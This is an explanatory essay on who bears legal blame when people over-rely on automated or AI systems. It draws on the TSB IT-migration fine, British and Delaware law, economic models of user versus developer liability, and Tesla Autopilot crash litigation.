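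On 17 April Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He had not asked SABIS for an updated letter or checked whether it had critically assessed what its subcontractors told it. The board's papers included a 972-page memo but not the original letter.

The data moved successfully, but customers had serious trouble using online, mobile and telephone banking, and the problems reached all 550 branches. The problems affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to fix them fully.

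The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes him as "over-reliant" on the letter. Services that TSB had already moved, such as its mobile app, had run into trouble in the months before. Abarca had helped write a report on those problems, but did not make sure TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the rest.

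The PRA did not find that he had been reckless, deliberate or dishonest. It also accepted that he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier date for the move, and that he never meant to go ahead before the bank was ready. It set the fine at 15% of his income for the year, then took off 30% because he settled early:

£777,357 × 0.15 × 0.7 ≈ £81,620

TSB paid the PRA and the FCA £48.65 million, nearly 600 times its former CIO's £81,620 fine. Scottish Financial News' *Former TSB CIO fined £81,620 for mismanagement of IT migration* called the personal fine an "unusual move".

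### What carries over to AI

Suppose a bank's head of lending buys an AI system that decides who gets a loan. The developer writes that it is confident the system will be accurate on the bank's customers, and she tells the board it is ready. If the system then wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, the PRA's reasoning applies to her almost directly, because she treated the developer's prediction as a test result. A good contract would not excuse her either, since the PRA found that it was not enough for the subcontractors' contracts to meet its rules. And if the system had already made strange decisions in a trial, she should have reassessed it before going further.

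AI might make a financial professional's position harder. Abarca's letter was 13 days old when the board considered the move, and the PRA criticised him for not getting a new one. FD Capital describes models that update weekly, so an assurance about such a model could be out of date within days.

The case is a weaker guide to what happens when someone accepts a wrong output. Abarca had one letter to read before a major decision, and its caveats were visible, while an adviser may see hundreds of fluent outputs a week with no caveats. Abarca could also have asked SABIS for evidence. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure may only produce another wrong answer, as the lawyers in *Mata* discovered.

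Abarca had far more control than most users. He had a team, a say in the timetable and access to consultants who wrote over 40 reports on the project. The case is therefore a good precedent for punishing the person who chose the tool, but not for punishing a junior adviser who had to use it.

It is unclear whether any regulator has yet punished an individual adviser, auditor or trader simply for trusting AI output. FD Capital says on its company blog that no enforcement case has set a precedent for how senior managers should oversee AI, but this is weak evidence and doesn't cover ordinary advisers or traders. A regulator might also treat such a case as unsuitable advice and barely mention the AI.

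These cases are also slow. Abarca's fine came almost five years after the failure, so a similar case about a mistake made with a chatbot in 2024 might not appear until 2029. Investigations are more common than fines. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

### When causing a bank to fail is a crime

Britain also has a criminal offence for senior managers whose decisions destroy a bank. Under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, prosecutors must prove four things:

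- A senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how the business was to operate, or failed to take steps that could have prevented it.
- At the time, the manager was aware of a risk that the decision might cause the institution to fail.
- The manager's conduct fell "far below" what one could reasonably expect of someone in that position.
- Carrying out the decision caused the failure.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. The offence covers senior managers of British banks, building societies and investment firms that the PRA regulates, according to the Act's explanatory notes. A financial adviser or a junior trader can't commit it.

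The mental-state test is stricter than the one for gross negligence manslaughter, which does not require the defendant to have noticed the danger. Suppose a bank's chief risk officer approves a huge expansion of property lending because an AI model rates the loans as safe. Property prices then collapse and the bank fails. If she trusted the model and never saw any risk of failure, she is not guilty, however careless she was. If her staff had warned her that the model's data included no fall in property prices, and that such a fall could make the bank fail, prosecutors would have a much stronger case.

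Awareness may be easier to prove than this suggests, since the Act requires only awareness of *a* risk, and almost any banker would admit that a very large bet might ruin the bank. The argument would then be about whether the banker's conduct fell far below the expected standard, and it would probably help her if other banks were using the same model. Prosecutors would also have to show that the lending decision caused the failure, even though a bank may fail because of several bad decisions and a panic among its depositors.

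Abarca could not have committed the section 36 offence, because it requires a bank to fail and TSB did not. When the section came into force, City A.M.'s opinion piece *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called it an "unworkable paper tiger". That seems about right for over-reliance, since even if a bank does fail, a manager who sincerely believed the machine's advice has a good defence.

### Directors who rely on experts

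By contrast, Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely on expert advice. Section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law makes them "fully protected" when they do so reasonably and in good faith, as Uebler (2020) explains in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*. Directors must believe that the advice was within the expert's professional competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). This protection is a defence for directors sued by the company or its shareholders, and it would not stop a regulator from fining a bank.

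Software probably doesn't count as an expert under section 141(e). Apart from the company's own records, the section covers information from officers, employees, board committees and "any other person" with the relevant expertise, and an AI system is not legally a person. California's version is similarly limited to specified persons, according to JD Supra. A judge could read "person" more loosely but seems to have little reason to. A human expert, unlike software, has a reputation to lose, and the company can sue them for bad advice.

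This may matter less than it seems, because a human usually presents the AI's work. If a finance director uses AI to prepare a forecast and gives it to the board, the board is relying on a report from an officer, which the section covers. A director who privately asks a chatbot whether to approve a merger doesn't have that protection, although she could still defend her decision on other grounds.

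A board must still exercise its own judgment when there is a human between it and the AI. Delaware law protects "good-faith reliance on competent experts, but not blind reliance", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Directors who use AI to monitor their company need not understand how the model works internally, but they must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it.

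TSB's board relied on Abarca's word in this way. Delaware law did not apply to TSB, but a Delaware board in the same position could have pointed to section 141(e), since Abarca was a senior officer reporting on his own field. A risk report from October 2017 would have weakened that argument, because it warned the board that TSB still did not understand its exposure to SABIS and the subcontractors. Directors who accept one paragraph of reassurance after reading such a warning will find it harder to show good faith.

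## How punishing users affects developers' incentives

The bodies that punish people for over-relying on AI, such as Britain's General Medical Council, often have no power over the companies that build it. A judge who fines a lawyer for citing a case that a chatbot invented usually has no claim before her against the chatbot's maker. Economists have modelled whether this leaves developers with too little reason to prevent errors, and the answer seems to depend largely on whether buyers can tell a reliable system from an unreliable one.

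### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. The metaphor comes from the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash and absorb the force that would otherwise reach the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of its nearest human operator.

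One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The cockpit's design made this harder to correct, partly because the control sticks gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which then came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and was starting to replace them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this plane.

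American news reports about Flight 447 focused on the pilots. Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots contributes to this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 did not malfunction, which left only the pilots to blame.

Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a court has since taken a very different view of this crash. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible". Prosecutors had appealed against a lower court's 2023 acquittal of both companies, and the companies said they would appeal against the conviction to France's highest court. The court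 fined each company the maximum of €225,000, which is a few minutes' revenue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The damage to their reputations may be greater, but a fine of that size, 17 years after the crash, gives a manufacturer very little reason to replace its sensors sooner.

Some accidents produce no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not tell from the machine that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Operators are more exposed to blame when they have some chance to step in, as people who over-rely on AI usually do.

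### How blame on users could protect developers

Investigators may search less hard for other causes once they have found a careless person. Elish recounts that days after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" but that charges against the backup driver were possible. Federal investigators described the software's failures two months later. If the user pleads guilty, the criminal case can end before anybody examines the engineering in court. The developer then avoids a penalty and embarrassing evidence, and its competitors learn less about what went wrong.

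An inquiry that blames the operators can still examine the design. In 1979 the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown, partly because operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. They thought there was too much water, and the control room had no gauge that measured it directly. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures, but one of its central recommendations was to design systems around the people who operate them. A commission trying to prevent another accident has more reason to examine the design than a prosecutor who already has a guilty plea.

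In a civil trial, jurors may assign most of the fault to the user. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to divide the fault in invented cases among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data. About a third of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again.

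One participant had originally given 40% of the fault to the company, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. Without the AI, the user's share rose to 45% and the victim's to 25%, while the company's fell to 30%. Another participant who had started with the same figures moved the AI's 15% to the company. In 48 of the 97 answers that originally included fault for the AI, the user's share was noticeably larger the second time. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because the remaining shares still have to add up to 100%. After allowing for that, the user's share still rose in 16 of 95 answers.

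Other research on blame is mixed. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI system share responsibility for a decision, people shift it towards the human. But Nguyen and colleagues summarise work by Lima and colleagues in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone, and the conditions they worked under did not change their views of the developer's responsibility. If jurors think the same way, a developer that makes its system harder to supervise might not be blamed more for it.

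Developers can also add a warning, which is much cheaper than redesigning the product. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, describes companies that disclaim responsibility for harm and rely on a "human in the loop" to catch errors. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous medicine, people then blame the nurse who failed to catch it. Elish mentions Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve automatic lane changes with the turn signal. This could make the car safer if drivers look before they signal, but it also makes a bad lane change the driver's decision. If courts accept that this transfers the blame, Tesla has less reason to find out whether drivers look.

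*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties could each reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. The book also notes that the person who approves the last step faces liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error does not.

### Why it could have the opposite effect

Users who fear punishment have a reason to demand better tools. A law firm fined for invented citations might pay more for software that links every citation to the real judgment. Developers would then gain or lose customers depending on how well their tools protect users from blame, even if no court holds a developer liable.

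Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, model a market of this kind. A developer earns a fee whenever a doctor consults its AI, and it chooses how accurate to make the AI for two groups of patients. The doctor consults it only when she is unsure which of two treatments is right. If she follows a wrong recommendation for a patient from the group that the AI serves less well, she is liable and the developer is not. (The model is based on an American rule against discrimination in healthcare, not on malpractice law.)

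As the doctor's liability rises from zero, she at first consults the AI less often for these patients. At higher levels of liability, the developer invests more in the AI's accuracy for them, and she consults it more often again.

An example with invented numbers, based on the paper's formula, shows why this happens. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100, consulting the AI has a net cost of 10, and the doctor is equally likely to start with any degree of confidence. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she faces no liability, she consults it in 60% of cases. If she loses another 100 whenever she follows a wrong recommendation, she consults it in only 40%. Raising the AI's accuracy to 95% would increase her use from 40% to 60% with liability, but only from 60% to 70% without it. In this example, making the doctor liable therefore doubles the extra business the developer gets from improving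 accuracy.

The doctor in this model knows how accurate the AI is and decides whether to use it. In real hospitals, managers often choose the software, while the radiologist takes the blame for its mistakes. She can complain, but the developer loses a sale only if the hospital listens. The argument about demand is more convincing for a lawyer who runs her own practice.

Punishing the user also doesn't stop the victim from suing the developer, as the civil verdict against Tesla over the Key Largo crash shows. How much a small share of the fault protects the developer depends on local law. Suppose a jury puts 20% of the fault for a $100,000 injury on the developer and the rest on the user. In some American states, the developer pays only its $20,000. Under a rule called joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $100,000 from either one, so the developer may have to pay all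 of it if the user has no money.

Elish worries that people who believe they were at fault may not pursue their legal rights. For example, a driver who was hurt while supervising an automated car badly might not sue because they never asked whether the car was defective.

### What happens when buyers cannot see accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a developer that sells an AI system to an expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, whose decisions can harm someone else. The expert cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. She chooses between a safe option, like settling a case out of court, and a risky one, like going to trial. The risky option earns her V, but with probability q the circumstances are bad, and then it damages her reputation and causes harm H, which is larger than V.

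The AI tells the user whether the circumstances are good or bad. With probability ρ, its answer rests on sound information and is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its answer is right only half the time, by chance. If ρ is 80%, the AI is therefore right 90% of the time.

Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on raising ρ above a publicly known baseline, and sets a price.
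2. The expert sees the price, but not the spending, and decides whether to buy.
3. If she buys, she gets the AI's answer and can pay k to verify it. Verification exposes a hallucination with probability m.
4. She chooses the safe or the risky option.

The paper compares three rules for who pays for the harm. Under user liability, the expert pays. Under developer liability, the developer pays if the expert followed the AI's advice. Under conditional liability, the expert pays unless she verified the AI's answer, in which case the developer pays.

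Under user liability, the expert is liable for all the harm, so she verifies the AI's answer exactly when it is worth doing. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy. The expert can't see how accurate the AI really is, so the price she is willing to pay depends on the accuracy she expects. The developer could therefore promise any accuracy and then save the money. She foresees this and pays only for baseline accuracy.

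Under developer liability, the developer does have a reason to invest. If the expert follows favourable answers without verifying them, harm occurs when the circumstances are bad, the AI is hallucinating and the coin toss comes out as "good". The developer's expected bill is then

q × (1 − ρ) × ½ × H

Raising ρ by one percentage point saves the developer 1% of qH/2. If the expert verifies, she catches some of the hallucinations, so the saving is only (1 − m) times as large. In a graph by De Chiara and colleagues, where q = 0.3, H = 20 and m = 0.8, verification cuts the saving from 0.03 to 0.006 per percentage point. They show that the developer may therefore choose an inefficiently low accuracy when experts get better at catching hallucinations.

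Developer liability also gives the expert less reason to verify. An expert who cares little about her reputation follows every favourable answer without checking it. One who cares a lot may verify too often, or avoid the AI because she knows she wouldn't check its answers.

User liability can be the better rule only if the AI is good enough to be worth using but still bad enough to be worth checking. With the numbers used for the graph, the paper's formulas make user liability better when the baseline ρ is between about 14% and 65%, and developer liability better when it is higher. These numbers are invented, so the exact range means little, but the model implies that the case for holding developers liable gets stronger once an AI system is so accurate that it is no longer worth checking.

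Conditional liability further weakens the case for user liability because it gives experts a strong reason to verify the AI's answers and makes the developer pay for errors they miss when they do. But it can also lead experts to verify answers just to shift the blame, and courts must be able to determine whether an expert verified. Once the AI is accurate enough that experts stop verifying despite this incentive, the developer escapes liability and stops investing.

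If buyers can see how accurate the AI is, user liability leads to the right amount of investment as well as checking, because the developer can charge for every improvement. De Chiara and colleagues think hidden accuracy is more realistic, since companies rarely disclose details of their training data and design. The model also makes user liability look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the expert can always pay for the harm and that she checks whenever checking is worthwhile. Experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt the second assumption.

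### A worked example with a bad checker

Suppose a tax adviser uses an AI tool to prepare returns. The tool gets 10% of them wrong, and each wrong return costs the client $1,000. The developer could cut the error rate to 2% at a cost of $40 per return. The adviser could check each return, which takes $30 of her time. The table shows the average total cost per return, including the cost of uncaught errors, for an adviser who catches 80% of the errors and for one who catches only 40% because of automation bias.

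| Who acts | She catches 80% | She catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 | $100 |
| Only the adviser checks | $50 | $90 |
| Only the developer fixes the tool | $60 | $60 |
| Both | $74 | $82 |

If the adviser catches 80% of the tool's errors, the cheapest option is to leave the tool as it is and let her check. This costs $30 for her time plus $20 for the errors she misses ($1,000 × 10% × 20%). If she catches only 40%, the missed errors cost $60, and the cheapest option is for the developer to fix the tool. Doing both is never cheapest, because the errors that remain after the fix cost only $20, less than the $30 check.

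Suppose that the adviser catches 40% of the errors and has to compensate her clients for the rest. With the unfixed tool, her cheapest option is to check, at an average cost of $90. With the fixed tool, she wouldn't check and would pay an average of $20 in compensation, so she would pay up to $70 more for that tool. The fix costs the developer $40. If the developer charges $55 more for the fixed tool, both gain $15. User liability therefore leads to the fix, even though nobody can sue the developer.

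This doesn't work if the adviser can't tell the two tools apart. A dishonest developer could advertise the fix, charge the extra $55 and save the $40. Advisers who suspect this will refuse to pay more, so an honest developer can't recover the $40 spent on the fix. Nobody then fixes the tool, and each return costs $90 instead of $60. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a similar "lemons market" for AI work, in which buyers can't distinguish safely verified outputs from reckless ones, and cheap, unaudited systems crowd out the good ones.

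If the developer had to pay for the errors, it would make the fix whether or not advisers could see the difference, because the fix would reduce its costs from $100 to $60 per return. If advisers were good at checking, making the developer pay would be a small mistake, because advisers would have no financial reason to check and each return would cost $60 instead of $50. In this example, wrongly relying on advisers costs $30 per return, compared with $10 for wrongly relying on the developer, though other numbers could easily reverse this.

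Even advisers who can see which tool is better may not expect to pay for most of the harm, because many errors are never discovered. If an adviser expects to pay for only a quarter of it, the unfixed tool costs her an average of $25 per return and the fixed one $5, so she would pay only $20 more for a fix that costs $40. In this example, the fix is worth selling to her only if she expects to pay for more than half of the harm.

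### How visible is reliability?

Real buyers are between the two cases. The adviser who catches 40% of the errors would notice about eight errors in 200 returns with the unfixed tool, but only one or two with the fixed one. She could probably tell the difference after one busy tax season. But if one tool made an error in every 1,000 returns and the other in every 5,000, she would need 20,000 returns to see the same gap. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

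Large buyers can test a product's reliability themselves, and users can share their experiences. Reliability is easier to judge in some fields than in others. A court decision about an invented citation may name the product, so lawyers can learn which research tools to avoid, whereas missed tumours are much harder to trace to the software. Punishing users should therefore put more pressure on developers of legal research tools than on developers of software that analyses scans, especially since lawyers are more likely than doctors to choose their own software.

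### What is different about criminal penalties

With civil damages, the developer can solve the problem of hidden accuracy by offering a guarantee. Suppose it promises to pay for every error in the tax returns. Its costs will then be $60 per return if it fixes the tool and $100 if it doesn't, so even an adviser who can't see the error rate can be confident that the developer will fix the tool. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise could commit a developer to invest more in avoiding infringement.

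An insurer could have a similar effect. A company that insures 10,000 tax advisers sees far more errors than any one of them does, so it can work out which tools cause the most claims and charge advisers who use them higher premiums. Even an adviser who knows nothing about AI would then have a reason to switch to a better tool.

Neither insurance nor a contract with the developer can spare the user a prison sentence or a criminal record. An insurer may pay for her lawyer, but she generally can't insure herself against a criminal fine. She also can't pass on the loss of a professional licence, although she might be able to insure part of her lost income. She can only reduce the risk by checking the AI's output more, finding a tool that she can see is better, or not using AI.

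Criminal penalties do have one advantage here, because they can be severe enough to make up for being rare. Suppose that investigators trace only one in 20 of the errors in tax returns. An adviser who uses the unfixed tool without checking its work would then pay an average of $5 per return to compensate clients, which is far too little to make her buy a better tool. A penalty that she feared as much as losing $20,000 would bring the average back up to $100. She would then pay for the fixed tool if she could recognise it. If she couldn't, she might go back to preparing returns by hand out of fear, even if she makes more mistakes than the AI does.

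The threat of prison doesn't remove the civil claim, so guarantees and insurance can still cover the damages. Criminal punishment weakens developers' incentives most when it replaces a civil claim, for example because the victim's family is satisfied with the conviction or can't afford another case. If the family wants compensation and the convicted user has no money, they have a good reason to sue the developer.

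## What happened to developers after users were blamed

A family that sues the developer has to persuade a jury that the developer shares the fault with the careless user. In the Key Largo crash case, the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, but Tesla still owes $243 million unless it wins its appeal. In other cases, developers were not charged, won at trial or settled on secret terms.

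### The driver in Key Largo

George McGee bought his Model S in early 2019, partly because he thought it would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On 25 April he was a few miles from home, in the dark, on a two-lane road that ended at a T-junction. Autopilot limits the car to 45 mph on roads like this, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed it, but the car kept steering itself. About 66 seconds later it hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

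McGee was reaching for his phone on the floor. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

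Autopilot had also locked the driver out 23 times in three months for not paying attention. He often got around the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On his last drive, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout.

McGee had never read the owner's manual. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that he had to stop at signs himself, but he thought it would stop for a parked car.

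### Why the driver's fault did not save Tesla

McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, leaving Tesla as the only defendant. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. Judge Beth Bloom rejected this in June 2025, because an injury can have several legal causes and a defendant's contribution need not be the main one. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design made drivers "complacent and over rely on" it, so McGee's over-reliance was evidence against Tesla as well as a reason to blame him.

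The plaintiffs said that Autopilot should not have worked on that road. Tesla's manual described the steering feature as only for highways and similar roads, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. The plaintiffs said Cadillac's rival system already restricted where drivers could switch it on. After investigating a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, the NTSB had recommended such limits to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not reply. The plaintiffs also complained that Autopilot monitored drivers badly and that the car did not react to obstacles it had detected.

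In August 2025 the jury decided that McGee was 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and the rest for Benavides's death. Tesla had to pay only its own share of this:

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

The other $86 million was McGee's share, and he had already settled. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. These punish a defendant for its own conduct, so McGee's fault did not reduce them.

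To win punitive damages in Florida, the plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In cases about car design, Florida's courts ask whether the manufacturer showed a disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". The jury therefore judged Tesla by something close to the criminal test for a careless driver, but with a lower standard of proof and no risk of prison.

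Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to the trade blog Electrek (2026). Assuming it expected a defeat to cost about $243 million, and ignoring legal fees, refusing made financial sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below one in four.

It also mattered that Benavides was a bystander. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. Blaming the user is therefore a much better defence against claims by a developer's own customers than against claims by bystanders.

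### The case for Tesla

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that no car in the world could have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator. It said that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars confirmed this, and that the plaintiffs' experts never found a comparable car with every feature they wanted. It also said that evidence about Elon Musk, other crashes and Tesla's handling of data had inflamed the jury.

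These are serious arguments, especially about automatic braking. They are less convincing about where Autopilot should work, because nobody can be sure of the plaintiffs' theory that McGee would have watched the road if the car had not been steering for him. One of the plaintiffs' experts admitted that it would be speculation to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, and drivers without it have run the same stop sign. The lockouts show only how inattentive he was with Autopilot on.

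The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, is more concerned with how the verdict could affect other products. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), it argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more. It says Tesla might have reduced its liability by leaving Autopilot out, even though such features could save thousands of lives, and calls this an "innovation tax". The Chamber also warns that jurors judge old products with hindsight, and that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, which can cause a crash with the car behind.

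The point about braking is good, but limiting where Autopilot works would have had a smaller downside, because Tesla had already told drivers not to use it on such roads. The Chamber is also right that nobody needs a warning about driving without looking, but it is much less obvious that a car will keep steering while its cruise control has stopped braking. Tesla did warn McGee about that, though only with a visual message more than a minute before the crash.

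Carmakers have watched the case closely because they fear similar verdicts, according to Fortune (2025). They were still selling driver assistance in 2026, but we can't tell which features they may have delayed or dropped because of the case.

### How blaming the driver could lower Tesla's bill

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Its strongest argument may be about the punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom ruled that *Banner* was different because its record contained much less evidence, and none that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. The Chamber replies that federal judges applying Florida law must normally follow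 Florida's appeals courts.

Florida also caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The Chamber says the cap should be based only on Tesla's $42.57 million share, while Bloom based it on the full $129 million. It adds that the US Constitution may limit the punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's share. The table shows what Tesla would owe if the compensatory damages stay the same.

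| Decision on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the jury's award | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap at three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limit to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Remove them | $0 | $42.6 million |

The court could also order a new trial or clear Tesla completely.

The Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1% at fault for a $1 million loss. It would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages if the cap depended on the whole loss, which seems excessive. However, the Chamber's rule would let a developer reduce its punishment by shifting blame to the user. In the Key Largo case, each percentage point of fault that moved from Tesla to McGee would cut the compensation Tesla owes by $1.29 million and the cap on its punitive damages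 by another $3.87 million, even though Tesla's conduct would be just as bad.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026, the same day as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber's case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with those briefs as the latest news. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can try again, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

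Electrek also reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs it did not have certain data from the crash, but an outside researcher retrieved it. The evidence that the car had detected the Tahoe came from the car itself. If a developer controls such evidence, a user can look like the only one at fault because nobody but the developer can see what the machine did.

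### When developers escaped

Uber was never charged over the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In March 2019 the prosecutor Sheila Polk announced in a short letter that she saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but she did not explain why. To convict Uber, prosecutors would have had to connect Herzberg's death to decisions by its engineers and managers, such as delaying hard braking or cutting from two operators to one. That is much harder than showing a jury a video of an operator looking down.

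Polk also made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its conclusions. The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the operator's failure to watch the road, but listed Uber's poor safety assessments and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury heard this evidence in their case.

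Tesla won an Autopilot case in California in October 2023. Micah Lee had died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph and hit a palm tree. His estate and his two badly injured passengers blamed Autopilot. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury decided nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

That verdict can be reconciled with the Florida one. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one car, such as a badly fitted part, while a design defect affects every car of that model. In the Florida case, Bloom threw out the manufacturing claim because nobody had shown that McGee's car differed from the others, and the plaintiffs won on design and warnings. The Florida jury also knew that Autopilot had been on.

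Many cases never reach a jury. Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, drove into a fire engine at about 70 mph. His brother was badly hurt. The judge in the resulting lawsuit allowed a claim that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's public statements misled customers. Tesla settled the lawsuit on secret terms before trial in September 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Carscoops called the lawsuit "potentially costly" in the headline of *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Tesla also settled a case in June over a pedestrian's death.

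凤凰网 suggests that Tesla has settled such cases faster since the Florida verdict, though it was already settling them before. A settlement costs the developer money, which puts some pressure on it to make the product safer. But when the terms and evidence stay secret, buyers don't learn which systems are dangerous, and other developers don't learn how much the failure cost.

The verdict amounts to less than one day of Tesla's 2024 revenue. Other claims are a larger threat, and Electrek puts them at up to $14.5 billion, although claimants often get far less than they ask for.

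The family of Martha Avila, who died in the Katy crash, has sued Tesla and the driver over an allegedly defective design, as Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. Their claim could still succeed even though the driver was pressing the accelerator, since McGee was pressing his too. But McGee never pushed the pedal more than 20% of the way down, whereas the NTSB found that the Katy driver pushed it all the way, so a jury would probably find it harder to blame the software.

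### Would jurors usually blame the machine?

The Florida jury put twice as much fault on the driver as on Tesla. Experiments suggest this is fairly typical. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

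In most over-reliance cases, the machine makes an error and the user fails to catch it. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automated cars and that regulators might have to set the standards instead.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make allowances for how hard it is to take over from a machine. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but they still blamed the driver most. This suggests that explaining automation bias to jurors may not be enough to protect users.

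Real jurors hear much more than these participants did. The Florida jury heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's warnings, its marketing and what the company knew about earlier crashes. If the jury had read only a one-page summary, it might have put even more of the blame on McGee. The punitive damages show that jurors can blame the user most and still want to punish the developer severely.

### What regulators changed

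The clearest changes to Tesla's products followed pressure from regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, found that Autopilot took over much of the driving but did too little to keep drivers attentive. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for encouraging people to trust the system too much.

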